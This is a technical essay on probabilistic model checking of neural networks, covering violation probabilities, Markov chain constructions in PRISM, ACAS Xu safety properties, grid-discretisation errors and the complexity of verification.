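# Probabilistic model checking of neural networks: computing how often a network violates a safety property

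## What a network verifier asks, and what a probabilistic model checker computes

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish what a trained network can and cannot output. Probabilistic model checking comes from a different area of computer science. It computes the probability that a system with random behavior, such as a communication protocol that sometimes loses messages, ever does a particular thing. Researchers have combined the two because an ordinary network verifier only determines whether a network can fail somewhere in a region of inputs, and people often also want to know how much of the region makes it fail.

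### Networks, input regions and forbidden outputs

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. In the notation of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, one of the early verifiers for such networks, the values $V_i$ of layer $i$ are

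$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

The last layer often omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. Once training has fixed the weights $W_i$ and biases $B_i$, the network is a function $f$ that always gives the same output for the same input. Any probability that comes up later must therefore come from the inputs.

A safety property consists of a region of inputs and a set of outputs that the network must not produce there. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, write the first part as a precondition $\mathcal{P}$ on the input and the second as a postcondition $\mathcal{Q}$ on the output. The verifier then searches for an input $x$ with

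$$\mathcal{P}(x) \wedge \mathcal{Q}(f(x)).$$

The running example is a tiny network with two inputs and one output. The inputs range over the square $[0,1] \times [0,1]$, and the designer wants the output to be at least 0, so $\mathcal{Q}$ is the condition that the output is below 0. For the input $(1, 0)$, the first layer computes $(5, -1)$ and the ReLU turns this into $(5, 0)$. The final weighted sum is $-5$, so this one input shows that the network violates the property.

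Verifiers report such a finding as SAT, for "satisfiable", meaning that a bad input exists. UNSAT means that no bad input exists, so the property holds throughout the region. The labels confuse newcomers because SAT means the property fails. Qualitative verification means deciding between these two answers.

The standard test case is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes the position and speed of the aircraft it is steering, the "ownship", and of a nearby "intruder", and recommends a horizontal manoeuvre. Its designers had stored the recommendations in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. The 45 networks replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. As Katz and colleagues describe them, each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs:

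- $\rho$, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- $\theta$, the angle to the intruder relative to the ownship's heading
- $\psi$, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$, the two speeds, in feet per second

Two more quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) and the previous recommendation (five values), determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. Each network outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system recommends the one with the *lowest* score.

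Ten properties of these networks have become fixtures of the field. Property $\phi_2$ covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. In that situation "clear of conflict" should not get the highest score of the five, or in other words should not rank as the worst possible advice. As inequalities, the input region is

$$\rho \ge 55947.691, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145, \quad v_{\text{int}} \le 60,$$

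with both angles free to take any value from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, and the forbidden outputs are those with $y_{\text{COC}} \ge y_j$ for each of the other four scores $y_j$. Katz and colleagues checked $\phi_2$ on 36 of the networks. It held on one and failed on 35.

Tools have improved a great deal since then, but they still solve the same problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual competition, in which a tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks. The score does not depend on how many counterexamples there are.

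### Why "unsafe" is not much of an answer

Of the 35 networks that violate $\phi_2$, one might fail on a millionth of the region and another on half of it, but the verifier would return SAT for both, with a single bad input for each. Marzari and colleagues point out that UNSAT establishes that there are no bad inputs in the region, while SAT leaves open how many there are and how likely the network is to encounter one in use. If the verifier returns SAT for every candidate network, its answers don't show which is safest or whether another round of training made a network better or worse.

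Katz and colleagues report that the $\phi_2$ failures were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous recommendation, so if that was a turn, they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Working this out required people who knew the system. Neither the verdict nor the single counterexample shows whether a failure is part of a broad pattern or an isolated point.

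Failure probabilities differ between networks, at least where they have been measured. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a safe output for nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. The bounds are 0.9847 and 1.0000 for network 1-6, and 0.9233 and 0.9721 for network 3-1. Network 1-6 therefore fails with probability at most about 1.5%, and network 3-1 with probability at least about 2.8%, so 3-1 certainly fails more often for this input distribution. These figures don't apply to $\phi_2$ as written above, because Li and colleagues count an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, whereas Katz and colleagues do so when it has the highest. The interval for 1-6 includes 1, so it doesn't show whether that network fails at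 all, and it may still take a qualitative verifier to find out.

### The violation probability

Quantitative verification replaces "is there a bad input?" with "how probable is a bad input?". Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, write the quantity as $\mathbb{P}_x[\mathrm{net}(x) \text{ is unsafe}]$, where $x$ is a random input. Spelled out, with $X$ for the input region, $U$ for the forbidden outputs and $\mu$ for the probability density of the inputs, the violation probability is

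$$p = \int_X \mathbf{1}[f(x) \in U]\, \mu(x)\, dx.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't, so the integral adds up the probability of exactly those inputs on which the network fails. If there are only finitely many inputs, each with its own probability $\mu(x)$, the integral becomes a sum:

$$p = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \in U]\, \mu(x).$$

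When all inputs are equally likely, the sum is the number of bad inputs divided by the number of inputs, a ratio that Marzari and colleagues call the violation rate. For their two-input network, they allowed each input two decimal places, which gives $101 \times 101 = 10{,}201$ points in the square. Of these, 8,951 produce a negative output, so the violation rate is 87.7%. Continuous inputs cannot be counted, so *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the rate as the share of the input space that the bad inputs take up.

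The figure of 87.7% is exact for the grid but only approximate for the square, because the network also accepts inputs between grid points. Marzari and colleagues reply that a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so the grid can always be made as fine as the machine allows. That is true in principle, but a step of 0.01 is far coarser than that. Katz and colleagues had already warned that an earlier method, which checked finite sets of points, might miss irregularities between them.

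Both formulas also depend on the input distribution $\mu$. Suppose a network has a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 and violates the property exactly when $x > 0.9$. If all inputs are equally likely, the violation probability is 0.1. It falls to 0.01 with density $2(1-x)$, which favours small inputs, and rises to 0.19 with density $2x$, which favours large ones. The network and the property are the same in all three cases, so interpreting a violation probability requires knowing which distribution it assumes.

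Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue for making safety depend on a distribution over inputs. Their reason is that both the processes networks model and the algorithms that train networks involve randomness, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every possible input. They suggest that it might be reasonable to count a network as robust if it goes wrong only on inputs that hardly ever occur. I find this convincing for sensor noise and weather, but not for an adversary, who will choose the bad inputs on purpose however rare they are. Mangal and colleagues also acknowledge that the true input distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated from data. Any error in that approximation carries over into the computed probability, however precisely it is calculated.

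Some requirements only make sense given a probability distribution over inputs. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a network that decides on job or credit applications. A standard fairness test divides the probability of a "yes" for a disadvantaged applicant by the probability for an advantaged one, and requires the ratio to be at least, say, 0.8. Because the test compares probabilities, no single applicant can be a counterexample.

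### Markov chains

A probabilistic model checker doesn't work on integrals. It works on a discrete-time Markov chain, or DTMC, which describes a system that moves at random from one state to another in separate steps. Following Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a DTMC is a tuple $(S, s_{\text{init}}, \mathbf{P}, L)$, where

- $S$ is a finite set of states,
- $s_{\text{init}} \in S$ is the state in which the system starts,
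- $\mathbf{P}(s, s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step, so that for every $s$ these numbers add up to 1,
- $L$ attaches labels to states, such as "unsafe".

The probability of the next move depends only on the present state. If the system stops in some state, that state has a move back to itself with probability 1. The probability of any finite path is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

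Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sends a message. From the initial state $s_0$ it always moves to $s_1$, labelled "try". From $s_1$, with probability 0.01 the channel isn't ready and the program stays where it is, with probability 0.01 the sending fails and it moves to $s_2$, labelled "fail", and with probability 0.98 the message gets through and it moves to $s_3$, labelled "succ". After a failure it starts again from $s_0$. After a success it stops. As a matrix, with one row for each present state:

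$$\mathbf{P} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 & 0.01 & 0.98 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The path $s_0 s_1 s_2$, on which the first attempt fails at once, has probability $1 \times 0.01 = 0.01$.

### A language for asking about them

To put a question to a model checker one writes a formula, usually in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The simplest formulas describe single states, with labels, "and" and "not". Temporal operators then describe whole paths, meaning possible runs of the system:

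- $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ ("next"): the second state of the path satisfies $\varphi$.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ ("until"): some state of the path satisfies $\varphi_2$, and every state before it satisfies $\varphi_1$.
- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually"): some state of the path satisfies $\varphi$. This is short for $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$.
- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always"): every state of the path satisfies $\varphi$.

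The last three can also take a step limit. For example, $\mathsf{F}^{\le k}\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ to hold within $k$ steps.

The operator $\mathsf{P}$ places a bound on the probability of a path formula $\psi$. The formula $\mathsf{P}_{\ge p}[\psi]$ is true in a state if the paths that start there satisfy $\psi$ with probability at least $p$, and the bounds $>$, $\le$ and $<$ work the same way. In the message example, $\mathsf{P}_{>0.98}[\mathsf{F}^{\le 2}\,\text{succ}]$ is false in $s_0$ because the probability of success within two steps is exactly 0.98, not greater. A bound on "always" can be restated as a bound on "eventually", because a system stays safe with probability at least $p$ exactly when it reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $1-p$.

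All these formulas are either true or false. The form $\mathsf{P}_{=?}[\psi]$ returns the probability instead. Storm's *Properties* notes that this form isn't, strictly speaking, part of PCTL, but it requires no extra computation, since the program has to compute the probability before comparing it with any threshold.

Storm and PRISM are the two widely used probabilistic model checkers. Both take a model and a formula, and Storm accepts much of PRISM's notation. A typical formula from PRISM's *Property Specification* is `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]`, which is true if the probability of more than five errors in the first 100 time units is below 0.1. Both tools also handle Markov decision processes, in which some steps involve choices without assigned probabilities. The probability then depends on how those choices are made, so the user asks for the lowest or highest probability over all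 ways of making them, with `Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?`.

### From formula to number

Suppose we want to know how likely the message program is to fail at least once, that is, $\mathsf{P}_{=?}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{fail}]$. The checker introduces an unknown $x_i$ for the probability of ever reaching a "fail" state from $s_i$. Two of the values are clear from the start. In $s_2$ the program has already failed, so $x_2 = 1$, and from $s_3$ it never moves again, so $x_3 = 0$. In the other two states, the probability is the average of the probabilities in the possible next states, weighted by how likely each move is:

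$$x_0 = x_1, \qquad x_1 = 0.01\,x_1 + 0.01\,x_2 + 0.98\,x_3.$$

Substituting the known values gives $0.99\,x_1 = 0.01$, so $x_0 = x_1 = 1/99$, or about 0.0101. This is slightly more than the 0.01 probability of failing immediately, because the program can also wait in $s_1$ for a step or two before failing.

The same recipe works for any finite chain. Let $S_{\text{yes}}$ be the states from which the event is certain and $S_{\text{no}}$ those from which it is impossible. Then

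$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & s \in S_{\text{yes}} \\ 0 & s \in S_{\text{no}} \\ \sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}(s,s')\, x_{s'} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The checker must first search the graph of possible moves to find the impossible states. Without this search, the equation for $s_3$ in the example would be $x_3 = x_3$, which every number satisfies, and the system would have no unique solution. The checker can then solve the equations by Gaussian elimination or by an iterative method that approximates the solution, and this stage can introduce rounding errors. A formula with a step limit $k$ is easier to check because it needs only $k$ multiplications by a matrix. For the message program, these give a probability of success of 0.98 within two steps and 0.9898 within three.

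The graph search can also answer the yes/no question of network verification. Kwiatkowska and colleagues observe that $\mathsf{P}_{>0}[\mathsf{F}\,\varphi]$ is true exactly when some finite path leads to a state that satisfies $\varphi$. To decide that, the checker only needs to know which moves are possible, not how probable they are. If a chain's first step picks one of finitely many inputs, each with positive probability, and its later steps run the network on that input, then checking $\mathsf{P}_{>0}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{unsafe}]$ is qualitative verification over those inputs, and computing $\mathsf{P}_{=?}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{unsafe}]$ gives the violation probability.

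## How a neural network becomes a Markov chain

A trained feedforward network has no randomness and no loops, so the only random transition in the Markov chain that describes it is the first, which picks an input.

The construction requires a finite set $X$ of inputs and a probability $\mu(x)$ for each input. Continuous inputs must first be discretised, which means replacing them with finitely many values. Discretisation can change the answer considerably, but for now we assume that there are only finitely many inputs to begin with.

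The construction also relies on each layer depending only on the layer just before it. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) define feedforward networks this way in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*. A state can therefore hold the values of just one layer. If a network has "skip connections", which feed the values of an early layer directly into a much later one, the state would also have to include those earlier values.

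### The construction

The network $f$ is a sequence of layers $f_1, \dots, f_L$, so $f(x) = f_L(\dots f_1(x) \dots)$. The set of forbidden outputs is $U$.

1. The chain starts in a state $s_{\text{init}}$. For every input $x$ there is a state $(0, x)$, and the chain moves there with probability $\mu(x)$.
2. From a state $(k-1, v)$, where $v$ is the list of values in layer $k-1$, the chain moves with probability 1 to $(k, f_k(v))$.
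3. A state $(L, v)$ of the last layer has a move back to itself with probability 1. It carries the label "unsafe" if $v \in U$ and "safe" otherwise. No earlier state carries either label.
4. The query is $\mathsf{P}_{=?}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{unsafe}]$.

As a transition matrix:

$$\mathbf{P}(s_{\text{init}}, (0,x)) = \mu(x), \qquad \mathbf{P}((k-1,v), (k, f_k(v))) = 1, \qquad \mathbf{P}((L,v),(L,v)) = 1,$$

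and all other entries are 0.

Each state includes the layer number because an input and a hidden layer can consist of the same numbers, say $(1,0)$, yet the network processes them differently. Without the layer number, they would be a single state with two different next moves.

### Why the answer is the violation probability

The claim is that

$$\mathsf{P}_{=?}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{unsafe}] = \sum_{x \in X,\ f(x) \in U} \mu(x).$$

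Every path starts in $s_{\text{init}}$ and then enters some state $(0,x)$. All later moves have probability 1, so only one path continues from there. It runs through the layer values for $x$ and then repeats the last state forever. Its probability is $\mu(x) \times 1 \times 1 \times \cdots = \mu(x)$. Since only states of the last layer can carry the label "unsafe", the path reaches a state with that label exactly when $f(x) \in U$. Two inputs may lead to the same hidden state, but their paths still differ in the second state, so no path is counted twice. Adding the probabilities of the paths that reach an "unsafe" state therefore gives the sum of $\mu(x)$ over all inputs $x$ with $f(x) \in U$.

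The equations from the previous section give the same result. From any state after $s_{\text{init}}$, the chain either certainly reaches "unsafe" or certainly doesn't, so the unknown $x_s$ is 1 or 0 there. The only remaining equation, the one for $s_{\text{init}}$, is the weighted sum above. The network is needed only during the search through the graph of possible moves, and the numerical stage just computes this sum.

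### An example with sixteen inputs

Take a network with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, with all sixteen combinations equally likely. The hidden layer has two units and the output is their sum:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

An output of 3 or more is unsafe. For the input $(3,1)$ the hidden values are $3+1-3 = 1$ and $3-1 = 2$, so $y = 3$ and the input is unsafe. For $(0,1)$ both sums are negative, so the ReLU replaces them with 0 and the output is 0.

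The sixteen inputs lead to only nine hidden states. The last two columns give the probability of each hidden state under two input distributions. In the first, all inputs are equally likely. In the second, $x_1$ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while $x_2$ stays uniform.

| $(h_1, h_2)$ | Inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ that lead there | $y$ | Uniform | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
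| (0,0) | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3), (1,1), (1,2) | 0 | 6/16 | 0.55 |
| (0,1) | (1,0), (2,1) | 1 | 2/16 | 0.125 |
| (1,0) | (1,3), (2,2) | 1 | 2/16 | 0.125 |
| (0,2) | (2,0) | 2 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| (2,0) | (2,3) | 2 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| (0,3) | (3,0) | 3 | 1/16 | 0.025 |
| (1,2) | (3,1) | 3 | 1/16 | 0.025 |
| (2,1) | (3,2) | 3 | 1/16 | 0.025 |
| (3,0) | (3,3) | 3 | 1/16 | 0.025 |

The last four rows are unsafe. With uniform inputs, the violation probability is $4/16 = 0.25$. With the skewed distribution, it is 0.1, because the unsafe inputs are exactly those with $x_1 = 3$. A qualitative verifier returns SAT in both cases, perhaps with $(3,0)$ as the counterexample, and would return UNSAT only if $x_1 = 3$ were impossible.

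In PRISM's language, the model looks like this:

```
dtmc

module network
  t  : [0..4] init 0;
  x1 : [0..3] init 0;
  x2 : [0..3] init 0;
  h1 : [0..3] init 0;
  h2 : [0..3] init 0;
  y  : [0..6] init 0;

  // draw the input
  [] t=0 -> 1/4:(x1'=0)&(t'=1) + 1/4:(x1'=1)&(t'=1)
          + 1/4:(x1'=2)&(t'=1) + 1/4:(x1'=3)&(t'=1);
  [] t=1 -> 1/4:(x2'=0)&(t'=2) + 1/4:(x2'=1)&(t'=2)
          + 1/4:(x2'=2)&(t'=2) + 1/4:(x2'=3)&(t'=2);

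  // hidden layer, then forget the input
  [] t=2 -> (h1'=max(0,x1+x2-3)) & (h2'=max(0,x1-x2))
          & (x1'=0) & (x2'=0) & (t'=3);

  // output layer, then forget the hidden values
  [] t=3 -> (y'=h1+h2) & (h1'=0) & (h2'=0) & (t'=4);

  // stop
  [] t=4 -> (t'=4);
endmodule

label "unsafe" = t=4 & y>=3;
```

The query is `P=? [ F "unsafe" ]`. According to the PRISM manual, each command has a condition (the "guard") before the arrow and one or more updates after it, each with its probability. A prime marks the new value of a variable. If a command has only one update, that update has probability 1, which can be left out. PRISM reports an error if the probabilities in a command don't add up to 1. Replacing the four fractions in the first command with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives the skewed distribution.

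The variable `t` serves as the layer number. The listing draws the two inputs one after the other, which is shorter to write than a sixteen-way branch. This adds four intermediate states, so the chain has 34 states instead of the 30 in the construction above, but each pair of inputs still has probability $1/4 \times 1/4$. States merge because the updates set old variables back to 0. If `x1` and `x2` kept their values, the checker would treat states with the same hidden values but different inputs as different, and the chain would grow to 53 states, although the answer would be the same.

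### How this compares with published descriptions

The closest published counterpart is a program called FANNet ("Formal Analysis of Neural Networks"). Naseer, Bhatti, Hasan and Shafique have used it to study how noise affects a small network that diagnoses the type of leukaemia from five gene readings. FANNet takes a patient's record that the network classifies correctly, adds noise to the readings, and checks whether the diagnosis changes. Only the noise is random, so each branch from the initial state would lead to one noisy version of the same record. The noise is limited to whole-percent values, but the number of branches still grows quickly. Noise from −10% to +10% on four readings gives $21^4 = 194{,}481$ noisy versions of a single record.

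In *Considering the Impact of Noise on Machine Learning Accuracy*, Naseer, Bhatti and colleagues (2024) describe the network as a "state-transition system" and the property as a temporal-logic formula, and they use Storm as the model checker. In her doctoral thesis, *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, Naseer (2024) adds that the model is usually a Markov chain. A diagram in the thesis shows a complete two-state chain, with all its probabilities, beside a neural network whose code is only "module DNN" and an ellipsis. This is compatible with the construction above, but the thesis doesn't list the states of the chain for the leukaemia network or give the probabilities of the different noise values.

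In the original, qualitative version of FANNet, the model checker selects the noise "non-deterministically", meaning that it may pick any noise vector in the allowed range, with no probabilities attached. If Storm received that model unchanged, as a Markov decision process, the highest probability of a wrong diagnosis for a given record would be 1 if any noise vector causes an error and 0 if none does, which is the same yes/no answer as before. Naseer describes the move to the quantitative version as a swap of one model checker for another, yet she reports probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so either the noise values or the patients must have received weights. She does not state these weights, though equal weights are the natural guess.

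The thesis does spell out the states for the qualitative version, as a Kripke structure, which is a graph of labelled states without probabilities. Suppose a network has two inputs and two output classes, and the noise on each input is either 0 or 1. The structure then has nine states: the initial state and one for each combination of the four noise vectors and two classes. It has no states for the hidden layers, because FANNet skips over stretches of states that have the same labels.

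The structure has 72 transitions. Eight lead out of the initial state, and the other 64 connect each output state to every output state, including itself. The model therefore keeps classifying, with different noise each time. If this graph were turned into a Markov chain, the query $\mathsf{P}_{=?}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{unsafe}]$ would no longer give the probability of an unsafe output for a single input. For example, if the sixteen-input network received a fresh random input at every step, it would give at least one unsafe output in ten steps with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 0.94, and the query would return 1. Recovering the correct 0.25 would require either making the output states absorbing, as in the construction above, or limiting the query to the first output with $\mathsf{F}^{\le 1}$.

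The improved version, FANNet+, merges all output states that have the same label, so two classes need only three states and six transitions. Merging doesn't change the answer to a yes/no question, which depends only on whether some transition leads to "misclassified". In a Markov chain, merging two transitions means adding their probabilities. The sixteen-input example would shrink to an initial state with a transition of probability 0.75 to "safe" and one of probability 0.25 to "unsafe". This chain is correct, but building it requires already knowing the probabilities that model checking is meant to compute.

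### What "exact" covers

Users of probabilistic model checkers often call the results exact, in contrast to estimates from random samples. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) more carefully describes the checker as computing the probability by exhaustive numerical analysis, "up to floating-point precision". Computers normally store a number such as 1/4 exactly but round 0.1, because 0.1 has no finite binary expansion. In the skewed example, the resulting error is far too small to matter in practice. It could affect only a query with a threshold, such as $\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.1}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{unsafe}]$, when the true probability lies exactly on the threshold.

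PRISM's ordinary variables are Booleans or integers from a finite range. This suits the example, where all the weights are 1 or −1, but the weights of a trained network have many decimal places. Multiplying everything by a power of ten gives integers, which get longer with each layer. If the inputs have two decimal places and the weights four, the values in the first hidden layer have six and those in the second have ten. Rounding after each layer keeps the numbers short, but the chain then describes a slightly different network, and the result is exact only for that network. Alternatively, the modeller can store only the inputs and compute the whole network in a single expression. The chain then has no hidden states to merge.

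FANNet checks for mistakes of this sort by comparing the formal model's outputs with the known labels of test records before it analyses any noise. Naseer, Bhatti and colleagues say this is meant to ensure that the model "fully and correctly" captures the trained network's behaviour. The check would probably catch a mistyped weight or a swapped pair of layers. But the leukaemia test set has 34 records, and a model could agree with the network on all of them and still differ from it on some noisy versions of them, especially close to the boundary between the two diagnoses, where noise changes the answer.

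An exact result therefore applies to a finite model with a particular grid of inputs, set of probabilities and version of the arithmetic. It also applies to the real network if the real inputs come from a finite set and the model reproduces the network's arithmetic faithfully, but not if the real inputs are continuous.

### The gap between a grid and a continuous input

Suppose a network has a single input $x$, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. To build a chain, one can divide this interval into ten equal cells and use the midpoint of each cell (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95) to represent all the inputs in it. Each midpoint then has probability 0.1.

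If the network is unsafe exactly when $x > 0.72$, the true violation probability is 0.28. The midpoints 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 are unsafe, so the model checker returns 0.3, which is close enough for many purposes. The estimate is too high because the model checker counts the whole cell from 0.7 to 0.8 as unsafe, although a fifth of it is safe.

If the network is unsafe only between 0.701 and 0.709, the true probability is 0.008, but the checker returns 0 because no midpoint falls into this interval. The yes/no answer is also wrong, since $\mathsf{P}_{>0}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{unsafe}]$ is false for the chain although unsafe inputs exist. The checker can also overestimate the probability. If the unsafe interval runs from 0.749 to 0.751, it contains a midpoint, and the checker returns 0.1 when the true value is 0.002.

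| Unsafe inputs | True probability | 10 midpoints | 100 midpoints | 1,000 midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x > 0.72$ | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| $0.701 < x < 0.709$ | 0.008 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| $0.749 < x < 0.751$ | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.002 |

A finer grid eventually makes the answer more accurate, but not every refinement improves it. In the last row, going from 10 midpoints to 100 changes the answer from far too high to one that wrongly indicates the network is safe. The checker's output does not show which of these situations has occurred. Finer grids also require much more computation when a network has several inputs. With five inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, 10 values for each give 100,000 combinations, and 1,000 values for each give $10^{15}$.

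Naseer's thesis contains a real example of a grid that misses violations. She checked ACAS Xu safety properties on evenly spaced inputs, a method she calls coarse-grain verification. For property $\phi_2$, about the distant and much slower intruder, the steps were 10,000 feet for the distance, 1 radian for the angles and 500 feet per second for the speeds. The intruder's speed in this property is at most 60 feet per second, so with a step of 500 the grid contains only one intruder speed. The method found no violations, although Katz and colleagues had found that 35 of 36 networks violate $\phi_2$. Naseer concludes that coarse sampling works only when large parts of the input region violate the property. Her check was qualitative, but a probabilistic model checker on the same grid would have returned a violation probability of 0.

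A midpoint misrepresents its cell only if the cell contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so the error can't exceed the total probability of these mixed cells. In all three rows of the table, one cell out of ten is mixed, and the error of the coarsest grid is indeed at most 0.1. Running the network on midpoints doesn't show which cells are mixed. That requires examining the network's behavior on entire cells, as the methods that give guaranteed intervals for continuous inputs do. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does this for networks that steer a system. Ordinary model checking would give the probabilities directly if the inputs were discrete. Because they are continuous, the method divides them into cells and computes an over-approximation, which may be too high but is meant never to be too low.

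### Is the chain needed for a single pass?

By the correctness argument above, the model checker's answer always equals a weighted sum over the inputs, so one could compute that sum directly instead. A short loop can run the network on each input and add $\mu(x)$ to a total whenever the output is unsafe. The loop needs no model file and uses the network's own arithmetic. It can also discard each input before going on to the next, whereas a model checker that builds the chain state by state has to store the chain.

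Temporal logic doesn't help much either. The chain's only cycles are the self-loops on its final states, which it reaches after $L+1$ moves, so "eventually unsafe" and "unsafe after exactly $L+1$ moves" have the same probability. The diagram in Naseer's thesis contains a more complex formula that puts "eventually always" before a description of good behaviour. On a chain that stops after one output, this formula means only that the output is good.

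The objection is therefore right when the goal is only to compute the violation probability of a deterministic network on a finite set of inputs, and the loop is the better choice in that case.

The formalism still has some practical advantages. One is that PRISM and Storm share a common language, so a user can run the same listing through two independently written programs and compare the answers. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) reports that users can also change Storm's solver or how it represents states. Such comparisons guard against bugs in the checkers, but not against a mistake in the listing.

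Merging is a weaker argument. In the example, the checker evaluates the output layer for nine hidden states instead of sixteen, partly because the ReLU sends six of the inputs to the state $(0,0)$. But all sixteen inputs still have to pass through the first layer. Merging will also be rare in a realistic network. Each hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 units with real-valued weights, so two different inputs will hardly ever produce the same 50 numbers.

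The case for a chain becomes much better when there is randomness inside the network. Suppose that the unit $h_1$ in the example runs on faulty hardware and outputs 0 with probability 0.1, whatever its input. Each input state then has two possible next moves, one with probability 0.9 to the correct hidden state and one with probability 0.1 to the state with $h_1 = 0$. (Where $h_1$ is 0 anyway, the two coincide.) The unsafe hidden state $(0,3)$ stays unsafe, but the other three unsafe states have a 10% chance of turning into safe ones, so the violation probability is

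$$\tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{3}{16} \times 0.9 = 0.23125.$$

The weighted sum now runs over combinations of inputs and faults. If each of 20 layers may or may not have a fault, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, for every input. A model checker works backwards from the output and computes one probability for each state, however many paths lead through it. This saves a great deal of computation when many paths share states.

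Spiking neural networks fit this description. Their units exchange pulses, called spikes, over time, somewhat like biological neurons, and in probabilistic versions a neuron fires only with a certain probability. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) represents each neuron, or each group of neurons, as a separate PRISM module with variables for its electrical potential and its spikes. Shared action labels make the neurons update together at every time step. The tool in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* can compute, for instance, how likely a spike is to travel the full length of a chain of neurons. Because the network itself is random, running it once on each input would not be enough to compute such probabilities.

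In such networks the timing of events also matters, as it does when an ordinary network is used repeatedly. A controller's output changes the situation it faces next. A language model adds each word to the text from which it produces the next, and both *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) treat this process as a Markov chain. In these chains, an event can have different probabilities under conditions such as "within five steps", "eventually" and "not until", and the violation probability of a single pass doesn't determine any of them.

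## Why computing a probability is harder than finding one failure

A verifier that looks for a violating input can stop as soon as it finds one, but the violation probability is a sum over all inputs, so no single input determines it. Complexity theory makes this difference precise by classifying problems according to how fast the work grows with the length of the problem's description. Its worst-case results show that some networks are hard to analyse, though any particular network may be easy.

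### Deciding whether a violation exists

The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof checkable in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it, so calling these problems "hard" assumes that this belief is correct.

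Katz and colleagues claimed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. The obvious short proof that a violation exists is the violating input itself, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that inputs are real numbers, and that Katz and colleagues gave no reason why a violating input should have a short description.

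Sälzer and Lange fix this by writing down one bit for each ReLU instead. The bit records whether the ReLU is active (it passes its sum on) or inactive (it outputs 0). With these bits fixed, the network is a linear function, and each bit adds a linear inequality. Linear programming can then decide in polynomial time whether the full list of linear inequalities has a solution.

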